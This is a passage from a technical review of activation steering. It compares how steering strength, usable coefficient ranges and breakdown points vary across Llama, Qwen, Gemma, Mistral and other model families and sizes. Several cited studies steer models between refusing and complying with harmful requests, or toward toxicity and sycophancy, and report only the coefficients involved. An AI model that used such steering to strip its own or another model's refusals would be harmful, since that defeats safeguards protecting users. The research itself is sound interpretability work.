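| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | −0.50 to 0.50 |

The upper limits differ by a factor of 50 when measured as coefficients and by a factor of nearly 6 when measured as relative strengths. The spacing of the grid cannot explain the remaining sixfold difference, because Qwen was already failing at a coefficient of 60, or a relative strength of 0.22, and the other three models easily tolerated that relative strength.

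Llama and Mistral are especially useful to compare because their residual streams have similar norms and their architectures are nearly the same. Llama's answers were still usable at a coefficient of 8, while Mistral's were already breaking down at 5. Something other than scale must cause this difference, possibly the steering vectors, which were derived separately from each model.

These limits come from tests of one behavior, using about ten prompts per coefficient and repeated with five samples of the data. They are also too wide, because the failure rule doesn't count bad text that ends normally.

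The blogger bamdad independently found that Llama 3.1 8B tolerates stronger steering than Qwen2.5 7B. When steered toward formality, Qwen responded most at a relative strength of about 0.04 to 0.055. The strongest setting that kept Llama's text coherent was 0.197. At 0.284, Qwen's accuracy fell to zero on both MMLU and GSM8K, while Llama's fell from 58% to 36% on MMLU and from 56% to 37% on GSM8K.

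bamdad used only one vector per model and concept, three random seeds and a crude word-based measure of formality, so the exact ratio is not reliable. But two studies with different behaviors and different definitions of failure agree on the order of these two models, and in both the gap is severalfold.

#### Different curves or different limits?

bamdad draws a stronger conclusion, that the shape of the response depends on the architecture. In Qwen, formality rose, peaked and reversed, just as sentiment did. In Llama, it kept rising until the text became incoherent, so a search that waits for a peak and one that stops at the coherence limit would pick different kinds of setting.

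The evidence for a general difference in shape is weaker. Fan and colleagues, who count only coherent answers as successes, found that success rose and then fell in all three of their models, including Llama. Bhandari and Wade also found the same shape in all four families. Positive coefficients gradually lengthened answers until their length grew out of control. Negative coefficients shortened them by at most 12 to 30% before the model suddenly produced empty outputs. The shape may therefore depend more on the behavior, and on how broken text is scored, than on the family.

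A model can also seem resistant to steering because the vector is bad. In Mistral 7B, bamdad's formality curve was flat in both directions. Vectors built from different subsets of the same pairs had cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 with one another, so the formality vector was mostly noise. Vectors for sentiment and verbosity in the same model were stable, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.93.

#### How much does rescaling explain?

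Pinto tested whether rescaling also makes the lower end of the window comparable across models, taking that end to be the coefficient at which the response reaches half its full size. In chat, this coefficient ranged from 4.8 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2,320 in Gemma 3 12B, a 479-fold spread over six measurements in five models. Dividing each coefficient by the length of the residual stream reduced the spread to 21.7-fold.

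Nearly all of the remaining spread comes from Gemma 3 12B. The other five measurements, from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, differ by a factor of 6.8 before rescaling and 2.7 after. Gemma's value is outside their range by a factor of about eight. Pinto had set a limit of 10 for calling the rescaled coefficients comparable, and the sample met that limit until Gemma was added.

In all three comparisons, rescaling reduced the spread to roughly its square root, from 50 to 6 in Bhandari and Wade's limits, from 479 to 22 in Pinto's full set, and from 6.8 to 2.7 without Gemma. With so few models, the close agreement is probably partly luck. Still, the results suggest that using relative strength removes about half of the difference between families on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore useful for planning a sweep, but the sweep is still necessary.

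Noise experiments suggest that the choice of vector does not fully explain the remaining differences. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) added noise in proportion to the length of each model's residual stream and measured the effect on recall of memorized text. The StarCoder and Pythia families, which have long residual streams, were less robust than OpenLLaMA, which has the shortest. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute noise in the first two families, but the noise was no larger relative to the length of their streams. Either those families are more fragile, or length is a poor measure of how much disturbance a model can tolerate.

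### Reliability across fourteen families

The broadest comparison of model families is *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These methods only partly resemble adding a fixed vector.

One of them, DoLa, compares the next-token probabilities at the final layer with those decoded from an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has risen. It does not add a vector. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised the score of the original Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52 and that of Pythia 6.9B from 0.37 to 0.52. The scores of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B did not change, and that of Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

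The other two methods are meant to replace examples in the prompt. A task vector is a residual stream recorded while the model reads five examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. It then replaces the stream for a new prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of average outputs from selected attention heads. Of the two, only the function vector is multiplied by a strength λ and added to the stream, as in CAA.

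Da Silva and colleagues tested both kinds on 11 tasks. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which steering reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

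The search for the best function vector varied the strength λ from 0.5 to 64, along with the layer and the number of attention heads. The best range of λ differed between models, as expected when vector and residual stream lengths differ. Some of the failures at default settings were therefore probably caused by the wrong strength, though the table doesn't distinguish these from failures caused by choosing the wrong heads.

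Scale does not explain the remaining failures. Even with the best settings, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half the accuracy of ordinary examples. Some models did not respond at any layer. However, these tasks require one exact word, which mean-difference vectors also handle badly, so the failure rate may be lower for traits such as formality. The study did not look for breaking points.

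### How measurement can create a family difference

Wu and colleagues audited 17 models from five developers by steering them toward concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. They measured how much each vector raised the log-probability of the target concept's words relative to those of a control concept. A concept passed if its vector favored the target's words, the control's vector favored the control's words, and random vectors favored neither. Both scores appear below for the four models closest to 8 billion parameters.

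| Model | Average effect, in log-probability | Concepts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0 | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 83% |
| Ministral 8B | 7.0 | 96% |

Ministral has the smallest effect but ties for the highest pass rate, so a ranking of families can depend on whether it measures how far steering moves the model or how consistently steering moves it in the right direction. Raj's ranking of four models also changed with the size of the capability budget.

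Testing a model at only one layer and strength can be misleading. In Qwen3 4B, 25% of concepts passed at a hand-picked layer two thirds of the way through the model, with a relative strength of 1. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, 79% passed. They caution against reading much into the exact gap, because the two figures come from different selection procedures. But an experimenter who had tested only the first setting would have concluded that this model is hard to steer.

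The strength with the largest effect also differed between models after rescaling, which is further evidence against a common scale. But the strengths Wu and colleagues selected are unsuitable as defaults for generating text. Their search started at a relative strength of 0.25, and Qwen2.5 7B was failing at 0.22 in the length experiment. They measured the probabilities of chosen words, so a setting could score well even if the model could no longer write a coherent answer.

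The audit's Qwen models and Phi-4 are base models, while the Llama and Gemma models it steered include instruction-tuned versions, so differences between families could reflect post-training. Wu and colleagues also warn that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect on the model's computation.

### What might cause the remaining differences

#### Normalization and very large entries

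Normalization explains why relative strength is a sensible unit, but where a model applies normalization does not explain the differences in the length of the residual stream. Gemma 2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, and Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 do not. Qwen's stream is still about 28 times as long as Llama's, even though neither model normalizes block outputs. To test properly whether normalization affects the windows, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different kinds of normalization and compare their windows. Da Silva and colleagues compared architectural features such as the number of layers and the type of attention, but not normalization, and none of the features they compared explained which models were hard to steer.

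A more promising explanation, though still a conjecture, is that a few entries account for most of the residual stream's length in some models. Bhandari and Wade discuss these massive activations, which can be orders of magnitude larger than the other entries, because they matter for compressing models. Suppose a stream has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000. Its length is about 1,002, but without the large entry it would be about 64. A push of length 64 spread over the ordinary entries is as long as all of those entries combined, yet its strength relative to the whole stream is only 0.06.

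Such a model would break at an unusually low relative strength. This fits Qwen2.5 7B, which has a long stream and a low limit, and the fragile families in the noise experiments. It fits Gemma 2 9B less well, because that model has the longest stream in the table and still tolerates 0.50. Researchers could test the idea by recomputing relative strength without the largest entries, which would take little compute because they have already saved the activations.

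#### Post-training and numerical precision

*Genesis Steering* (2026) partly tested the effect of post-training by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model with its own recipe. It measured the smallest coefficient that switched a model between refusing and complying. On a set of harmful requests, the typical prompt switched at 0.82 to 2.46 in Tülu and 0.87 to 2.49 in Llama, depending on the vector. Refusal steering therefore began to work at almost the same coefficients under both recipes. Either model could still differ greatly from the shared base, and the two could still break down at very different coefficients.

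For the other methods, Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse.

Of the possible causes, numerical precision has the clearest evidence against it. Bhandari and Wade repeated the length experiment with model weights stored in 8 and 4 bits instead of 16. The curves kept their shape and broke down at about the same coefficients, so a difference in precision is unlikely to explain a severalfold gap between families.

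#### Depth

The depth at which a model represents a behavior clearly affects steering, but how much it contributes to the gap between families is unknown. The best layer for function and task vectors varied widely between models and tasks. Bhandari and Wade steered every model at half its depth, which may have suited some models better than others.

Activations can also grow abruptly with depth. *Look Before You Steer* reports activation lengths of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B and 188 at layer 24. Relative to the activations, a steering vector of fixed length is therefore about 2.5 times weaker at layer 24 than at layer 22, which is roughly the difference that remained between the non-Gemma models in Pinto's comparison. To separate the effect of depth from that of model family, an experimenter would need to find the full window at several layers of each model and compare the widest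 windows.

#### Tokenization

Tokenization may explain some of the difference between families, though this is conjecture. When the vector is added at every token, a model that splits a sentence into more tokens is steered more times over that sentence. Tokenization can also distort the measurement. The log-probability of a word is the sum over its tokens, so a word split into three tokens has more terms that steering can change than a word stored as one. Some of the gap between Gemma's effect of 21.0 and Ministral's 7.0 could come from this distortion. Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern with vocabulary size, but their models also differed in many other ways. Scoring only words that are a single token in every model would remove the distortion from the measurement, but not the difference in how often the vector is added.

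## How windows change with model size

The two most direct comparisons of small and large models from one family seem to conflict, but both can be right. In Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model still responds well at coefficients about three times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model tolerates. In Llama 2, the same kind of steering has less effect in the larger models. If larger models need larger coefficients for the same effect, steering them will look weak in a test that uses only a small coefficient. But neither study reports relative strength, so the difference in range could come partly or wholly from a difference in units. The larger Llama 3 model also does not tolerate steering better by every measure.

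### Llama 3 8B and 70B

Hao and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of both models with CAA vectors for behaviors such as the Big Five personality traits, political bias and power seeking. They first swept the layers at coefficients of 1 and −1, and chose layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model. They then swept the coefficient from −10 to 10 at those layers. They tested the models on two-option questions from the same collection as the training pairs, and measured the change in the percentage of questions on which the model chose the answer that shows the behavior.

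Averaged over the behaviors, the score rises for coefficients between 0 and about 2 in the 8B model, and between 0 and about 6 in the 70B model. The peaks are about equally high, and Hao and colleagues describe the 70B model's curve as a horizontally scaled version of the 8B model's. The larger model's useful range is about three times as wide, whether 2 and 6 mark the peaks or the points where the gains end. Past that range, both models start to write gibberish.

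The peak gain varied widely across behaviors, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the 8B model and 9.5 in the 70B model. The threefold ratio is based on averages, so it may not hold for every behavior.

Both models also answered 540 new questions written to resemble real requests, and an unsteered Llama 3 70B scored the answers. As the coefficient grew, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model. But steering had no clear effect on behavior in these answers, so the 70B model's slower loss of coherence does not amount to a wide window. The judge may also have favored answers from the 70B model, which was a steered copy of itself, and Hao and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against human scores.

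### The larger model loses more on MMLU

In the same study, at a coefficient of 2 and with vectors built from 89 pairs, accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell by 8.4% in the 70B model and rose by 3.7% in the 8B model. The 70B model also did worse than the 8B model at each of the nine smaller sample sizes. These results suggest that the 70B model does not simply tolerate steering better, since it would then lose less knowledge at a given coefficient.

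Negative numbers in the table must be losses, even though its title calls the numbers "degradation", which would make 3.7 a loss and −8.4 a gain. Hao and colleagues report that more pairs led to less degradation, and that the best vectors came from 89 pairs in the 8B model and 55 in the 70B model. Those columns have the highest numbers, 3.7 and −7.4. If negative numbers were gains, a vector from a single pair would have raised the 70B model's accuracy by 60%, which is impossible for a model that normally answers about four in five MMLU questions correctly.

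With a capability budget of 5%, the breaking point for the 89-pair vectors would be at a coefficient below 2 for the 70B model and above 2 for the 8B model. The 70B model has the wider window if the upper end is based on the behavior score, but the 8B model does if it is based on MMLU.

Differences in vector length between models cannot explain both results. If a coefficient of 2 is a relatively weak push in the 70B model, that would explain why the behavior holds up to a coefficient of 6, but it would make the loss on MMLU more surprising. A relatively strong push would explain the MMLU loss but not the wide range for the behavior.

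Some of the gap may be noise. Hao and colleagues used MMLU's "dev" split, which has only 285 questions. The 8B model's gain is at most ten questions and could easily be chance. The 70B model's loss is about twenty questions, which is harder to dismiss, although every vector was tested on the same questions, so their results aren't independent. Repeating the test on MMLU's main test set, which has about 14,000 questions, would settle whether the loss is real.

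### Refusal in Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the three chat models toward and away from refusal. At each layer they averaged the differences between refusing and complying answers, then rescaled the average to the typical length of the individual differences. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer, one at a time, and recorded the change in how often the model picked the refusing answer. They did not sweep the coefficient.

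The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarize the decline with an exponential curve, where *x* is the number of parameters in billions and *y* is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

The best layers were about 40% of the way through each model. The table shows the formula's values and roughly how many layers come after that point.

| Model | Peak effect from the formula | Layers in the model | Layers after the steered one |
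|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.21 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.09 | 40 | 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.08 | 80 | 48 |

The formula has three adjustable numbers and describes three models, so it can pass through all three points exactly. Many other curves could do the same, so the close fit is no evidence for an exponential law.

About 92% of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, a more than fivefold increase in size, the effect falls by only 0.01. This could be the start of a trend that levels off, or something peculiar to the 7B model.

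The formula also fails outside the range of the data. If *y* is a change in probability, it cannot exceed 1, but the formula gives a value above 1 for any model with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. Above 13 billion, the formula is practically flat, predicting almost the same effect for a model with 20 billion parameters as for one with 700 billion.

The drop from 7B to 13B is probably real. In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test of refusal, adding or subtracting the vector also moved the 13B model less than the 7B model, and the two models' baselines were too similar to explain the difference. But both results come from the same two models, so their agreement is only weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

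### How both results can hold

Suppose the larger model's response is the smaller model's response stretched sideways by a factor *k*:

effect in the large model at α = effect in the small model at α/k

In an invented example, a behavior has a baseline of 50%, and its log-odds rise by 1 per unit of coefficient in the small model. The stretch factor is 3, the same as in Llama 3. The text breaks down above a coefficient of 2 in the small model and 6 in the large one.

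| Coefficient | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% |
| 2 | 88% | 66% |
| 3 | broken | 73% |
| 6 | broken | 88% |

At a coefficient of 1, steering produces a gain of 23 percentage points in the small model and 8 in the large one, so an experimenter who tested only that coefficient would conclude that steering weakens with size. Sweeping the coefficient shows that both models have the same peak and that the window is three times as wide in the large one. The single-coefficient test resembles the experiment by Ali and colleagues, and the sweep resembles the one by Hao and colleagues.

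In the example, the gain at a coefficient of 1 differs by a factor of 2.8, which is roughly compatible with the 2.6-fold difference in effect between Llama 2 7B and 70B. The 13B model fits less well. Its effect is already 2.3 times smaller than the 7B model's, so its curve would have to be stretched almost as much as the 70B model's, even though it is much closer in size to the 7B model. If the curves do stretch, the amount does not closely follow the parameter count.

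A coefficient sweep in Llama 2 could refute this account. If the account is right, a large enough coefficient should change the 70B model's refusals as much as the best coefficient changes the 7B model's. If the largest change in the 70B model were far smaller, stretching could not explain the decline. Ali and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which researchers scale up the vector while monitoring the model's capabilities.

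Existing Llama 3 results allow a second test. Hao and colleagues swept layers with coefficients of 1 and −1, at which the 70B model's effect should be about a third of the 8B model's. If the effects were equal instead, the larger model would have the same onset and a longer plateau, and the decline in Llama 2 would need a separate explanation.

#### Neither study reports relative strength

Hao and colleagues leave the best ratio of vector length to residual stream length to future work. Ali and colleagues rescale their vectors, but only to the typical distance between the two kinds of answer in each model. This does not show how large the added vector is compared with the residual stream.

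The missing ratio could explain the drop from Llama 2 7B to 13B, which is a factor of 2.3. In the Qwen3 series, Wu and colleagues found that this ratio varied by a factor of 2.25 without following model size. If the effect is roughly proportional to relative strength, ordinary variation between neighboring models could produce the whole drop. Wu and colleagues also note that raw units can create an apparent decline with size as easily as an apparent rise.

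For Llama 3, dividing the length of each model's steering vector by that of its residual stream would show how much of the threefold difference in window width comes from differences in scale. If this ratio in the 70B model is a third of that in the 8B model, the two windows are equally wide in relative strength. If the ratios are equal, the larger model tolerates stronger steering on this test.

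### Other series at a shared coefficient

Four other size comparisons used the same coefficients for every model, and their results conflict. None located both ends of a window.

#### Choosing tools

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering works better in larger models. The experiment gives a model a request and a list of 15 tools, such as one for the weather and one for scheduling. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations before it calls one tool and before it calls another. The researchers add this vector once, at the last layer and the last token of the prompt, with a coefficient of 0.7. They then count how often the model calls the target tool across all 210 ordered pairs of tools.

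| Gemma 3 | Calls switched | Qwen 3 | Calls switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31% | 0.6B | 45% |
| 4B | 56% | 1.7B | 69% |
| 12B | 73% | 4B | 71% |
| 27B | 78% | 8B | 77% |
| | | 14B | 78% |

The leveling off near 78% is an artifact. Four of the tools have names that start with "get", and steering at the last layer can change only the first token, so at most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%) can switch. The largest models are at this ceiling.

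This experiment measures effect size and gives a hint about onset. As the coefficient grows, a model's call flips abruptly at one point. Larger models have a higher share of switched calls at 0.7, so more pairs have already passed that point and onset appears to come earlier. The experiment does not measure damage, because nobody scored whether the rest of the call was right.

The trend is weaker with tools from real applications. For a set of airline tools, the four Gemma models, from smallest to largest, switched 60%, 57%, 70% and 47% of the calls. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the margin of error is nearly 20 percentage points either way.

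#### Factual concepts in Pythia

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, suit a size comparison well because they were trained on the same data in the same order. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested 23 pairs of one-word answers, such as Europe and Asia, on five of these models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
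| Average gain in the target's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The first row counts "steerable" concepts, meaning those whose linear accessibility score exceeded 0.1 at some layer. Larger models have more of them, but the score only predicts that steering should work. The second row gives the measured effect of steering. The average gain more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410M model has the highest gain. Apart from the weak result for the 160M model, the gain shows no clear trend with model size. It also measures only the size of the effect, not the width of any window.

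#### Transfer between languages

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) steered Gemma 2 models of several sizes with a coefficient of 2 to help them apply their English abilities in other languages. Accuracy on a multilingual version of HellaSwag improved more in the smaller models, and stable effects were harder to get in the larger ones. This effect was also measured at a single coefficient, so it could equally mean that larger models need larger coefficients or that they are less steerable. Larger models may also have had less to gain, if they were already better at those languages.

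#### Effect and damage together in OLMo 2

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, call the earlier evidence on model size contradictory. They steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B toward toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text, trying four kinds of vector at ten strengths for each behavior. To measure damage to the text as well as steering effect, they scored each setting by the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and variety of vocabulary.

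Of the 16 combinations of failing and steering vector, the 7B model scored significantly higher in 8 and the 32B model in 2. Stronger steering also made the answers to different prompts more alike, and this happened faster in the 32B model. Coherence scores for single answers don't detect this kind of damage.

This comparison may not show that larger models have narrower windows, because it covers all ten strengths, and those strengths may suit the 7B model better. Deshpande and colleagues added a vector at every layer. The 32B model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so the 32B model received twice as many additions at each strength. It may have been above its window for much of the sweep, or below it if its residual stream has a much larger norm. Comparing each model at its own best strength would remove most of this uncertainty. Deshpande and colleagues also caution that two models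 from one family are not enough for a general conclusion about size.

A smaller, informal test steered Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with features from sparse autoencoders. It scored behavior and coherence only at strengths picked by an automatic tool or a language model, so it does not measure the width of a window. Steering with the automatic tool lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. In the 70B model, features picked by a language model did better than the tool's on both scores. The method of picking features can evidently change the result within one model, so it is harder to attribute a difference between two models to their size.

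### Series with tuned settings

Wu and colleagues audited 17 models, tuning the layer and relative strength for each model instead of using one coefficient for all of them. The table shows the average effects, in log-probability, by model family and size.

| Family | Models up to 14B | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 9.4, 1.7B: 17.2, 4B: 6.9, 8B: 13.2, 14B: 13.1 | 32B: 4.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0, 3B: 13.1, 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 |
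| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 |
| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 |

The Qwen3 models show no detectable trend from 0.6B to 14B. The fitted slope is +0.31 per doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). Over about 4.5 doublings, that interval corresponds to a total change between −0.5 and +3.3, compared with an average effect of 12. A decline of more than half, as in Llama 2, is well outside that range.

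The interval reflects only the choice of concepts, though. The Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, and neighboring sizes differ far more than any trend would predict, with an effect of 17.2 at 1.7B and 6.9 at 4B. With only five models, such differences could hide a real trend in either direction.

The audit runs each model at its own best setting, so it compares the heights of the peaks. It finds no trend with model size, which agrees with the equal peaks in Llama 3 8B and 70B. The audit cannot show whether the curves stretch as models grow, because tuning the strength for each model removes any stretch from the comparison.

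Comparing models at the same relative strength would still have produced a false trend. With a relative strength of 1 at a layer two thirds of the way through each Qwen3 model, the share of concepts that passed the audit's tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest. This looks like a sharp drop in the bigger models. With tuned settings, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The tuned layer was about 80% of the way through every model, so the fixed layer was too early for all of them, but it lowered the share much more in some models than in others.

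#### From 24 to 72 billion parameters

Steering still works in the largest models. The effect is clearly above zero in all five models of 24 billion parameters or more, including Qwen2.5 72B, where it is 7.1.

The effect is less than half as large in Qwen3 32B as in Qwen3 14B, and the same is true of Llama 3.1 70B compared with the 8B model. The decline may be real, but the search for settings was also coarser in the larger models. It covered relative strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, while the search in the main Qwen3 series also included 0.25 and 4. Because the effect tends to peak at low to intermediate strengths, the coarser search could have missed the best setting. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude only that the effect exists at this scale.

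If the larger models do peak below 0.5, they tolerate a smaller relative push than the search assumed, which would mean a narrower window. Running the 14B model on the coarse grid would show how much of the drop comes from the search. The researchers stored the larger models' weights at lower precision, but this is unlikely to have caused the drop. In Qwen3 32B, the effect was 4.9 in one format and 4.3 in the other, and the intervals overlapped.

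#### The belief model at 70B

The belief model fits Llama 3.1 70B about as well as it fits the 8B version, so the response is S-shaped at both sizes. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the larger model needed fewer examples in the prompt to take on a trait, often only a few.

A good fit in both models does not show that the curve is equally steep in both or holds over the same range of coefficients. The fitted pull, *a*, would directly measure the stretch. To reconcile the two Llama studies, *a* would have to be about a third as large in the 70B model as in the 8B model, so that each unit of coefficient moves the log-odds a third as far. Bigelow and colleagues have already fitted *a* for both models, but they do not compare the two values or the coefficients at which the formula stops working.

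### Explanations for an effect of size

Researchers have proposed three reasons why larger models might respond differently to steering. Each fits some of the results, but none explains the loss on MMLU.

#### More downstream computation

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. They compare the vector to a single thought, which matters less the longer the thinking goes on. Each later layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so the steering vector becomes a smaller part of the total.

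The paper's own results do not fit a simple version of this idea. Llama 2 13B has about 5 more layers after the steered one than 7B does, and the effect is less than half as large. The 70B model has about 24 more than 13B, but the effect is almost the same. The number of remaining layers therefore cannot be the main cause, although what those layers do might be.

The results of Wu, Wang and colleagues are compatible with the explanation. They steered at the last layer, where no later layers could dilute the vector, and the effect did not weaken with model size. Testing the explanation properly would require repeating the size comparison at middle layers.

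Later layers can also actively counteract steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic with features from sparse autoencoders. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped in the middle of an answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question while the steering was still on. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. Switching off 26 features linked to this behavior reduced the rate of repeated attempts to answer by 25%.

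This kind of resistance could raise both ends of a window, since the model undoes some of the intended effect and some of the damage. But at 3.8%, it is far too rare to stretch a whole response curve threefold. It also cannot explain the results for refusal in Llama 2, because a model that answers with a single letter cannot correct itself. Subtler resistance that never appears in the text might be more common.

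#### More robust representations

Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more robust representations and so handle unfamiliar activations better. This fits the slower loss of coherence in Llama 3 70B.

Greater tolerance for steering does not explain why the behavior peaked at about the same level in the 70B model but at a larger coefficient. If tolerance were the only difference, the behavior should have kept increasing for longer and reached a higher peak. Each unit of coefficient must also have had less effect on the behavior. A push that is weaker relative to the residual stream would reduce both the effect and the damage, even if the models were equally robust.

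On MMLU, the 70B model was less robust even to the noisy vector from a single pair. A fairer test would add random vectors of equal relative strength to both models and compare how much coherence and accuracy each loses. Robustness would be a good explanation if the larger model lost less of both. The existing results suggest that it would lose less coherence but more accuracy, in which case a single notion of robustness would be too simple.

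#### Better-separated concepts

A model that separates a concept more clearly from everything else should give a cleaner steering vector. More of the vector's length would then contribute to changing the behavior, so the behavior would start to change at a lower relative strength. The window could therefore widen even if the text still degraded at the same relative strength.

Several results fit this. In Pythia, the average accessibility score rose from 0.055 in the smallest model to 0.118 in the largest. Hao and colleagues also built vectors from single pairs of descriptions, such as seeking control and deferring to humans. These vectors moved Llama 3 70B in the intended direction but worked less well in the 8B model, which suggests that one pair identifies the concept better in the larger model. The earlier switching of tools in larger Gemma and Qwen models also fits.

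Ali and colleagues report a further, much weaker sign. They found that the best layer for adding the refusal vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart in Llama 2 7B, one apart in 13B and identical in 70B. They suggest that larger models have more distinct features, which would allow more precise steering. But a difference of one or two layers could easily arise by chance when neighboring layers work about equally well.

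Better separation should also make steering more effective at a fixed relative strength, so it cannot by itself explain why steering affected refusal less in the larger Llama 2 models. If separation is better in those models, the added vector must have been smaller relative to the residual stream, or later layers must have counteracted it.

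## How to choose coefficients for a new behavior or model

A coefficient that worked for another behavior or model is a starting point for a new one, and a short sweep around it locates the usable range. If that range is narrow or empty, applying the steering vector differently may help more than testing more coefficients.

### Converting a known coefficient

The usual conversion holds relative strength fixed:

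α_new = α_old · (m_old / r_old) · (r_new / m_new)

The relative strength of steering is the coefficient times the length of the steering vector, divided by the mean length of the residual stream at the steered layer. Suppose a coefficient of 1 works with a vector of length 2 in a model whose residual stream has length 10. The relative strength is 1 × 2 / 10 = 0.2. If the vector has length 3 and the residual stream has length 30 in a new model, the coefficient should be 0.2 × 30 / 3 = 2 to keep the same relative strength. For a new behavior at the same layer of the same model, the residual stream length cancels out and only the two vector lengths matter.

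The result is only a starting point, because equal relative strength does not give equal effects. Raj used this conversion to steer four models at a relative strength of 0.2 at seven depths and measured how much steering toward one behavior changed the other six. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. The effect also depends on the vector's direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a built-in vector for each concept. Even when these vectors are rescaled to length 1, the same strength shifts the output scores more for some concepts than for others.

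It therefore makes sense to choose the layer before converting the coefficient. Herbster and colleagues got their best results 29 to 40% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, but halfway through Qwen3.6 27B. They recommend searching only the middle layers with a small set of test prompts, because the differences between layers were large compared with the noise.

A second way to convert coefficients is to measure steering in units of the contrast that produced the vector, as *FearCaut-Qwen* does. A coefficient of 1 then always means one average difference between the two kinds of example. If the vectors haven't been rescaled, the coefficient carries over unchanged, so in the example above it would stay at 1 instead of rising to 2.

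Herbster and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Their vectors are as long as the gap between the two groups of examples, and the best coefficients for honesty, compassion and non-toxicity were 4, 2 and 3 in Llama and 5, 3 and 3 in Qwen. But they tried only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so they could not have found a large difference between the models. Without a direct comparison of the two conversions, it is safest to sweep a range that includes the coefficients given by both.

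Models have differed almost sixfold in the relative strength at which they broke down, so the sweep should run from about one-sixth of the converted value to about six times it. For a converted coefficient of 2, seven values that double from 0.25 to 16 cover this range.

### The two-step search

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a search in two steps. They derive it from their theory and do not present it as a tested recipe.

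1. Find the largest coefficient before the model clearly degenerates. The signs are that nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Below that coefficient, choose the value that brings out the behavior most while staying within a quality limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

The first step takes little compute because it requires no generated text or judge. The experimenter runs the steered model once on each of a few unrelated prompts and compares the next-token probabilities. If the same few words are the most likely after a question about cooking and a question about tax law, the coefficient is too large. This check sets only a loose upper bound, because text can become incoherent while the prompt still affects it. The choice of coefficient therefore depends mostly on the quality limit in the second step.

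Cross-entropy rises quadratically with the coefficient near zero, so the experimenter can skip some runs in the second step by extrapolating. If a coefficient of 1 raises cross-entropy by 0.02, a coefficient of 2 should raise it by about 0.08, and the increase should reach a limit of 0.1 near a coefficient of 2.2. The rule fails at larger coefficients, so the experimenter still has to measure the damage at the chosen value.

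This invented sweep covers two behaviors: using a formal tone and ending each answer with a question. Onset means a rise of 10 percentage points. The limits are a coherence score of at least 84 and an accuracy loss of at most 3 points.

| Coefficient | Formal tone | Coherence | Accuracy loss | Closing question | Coherence | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 93 | 0 | 5% | 93 | 0 |
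| 0.25 | 21% | 93 | 0 | 5% | 93 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93 | 0.1 | 5% | 92 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 33% | 92 | 0.3 | 6% | 91 | 1.1 |
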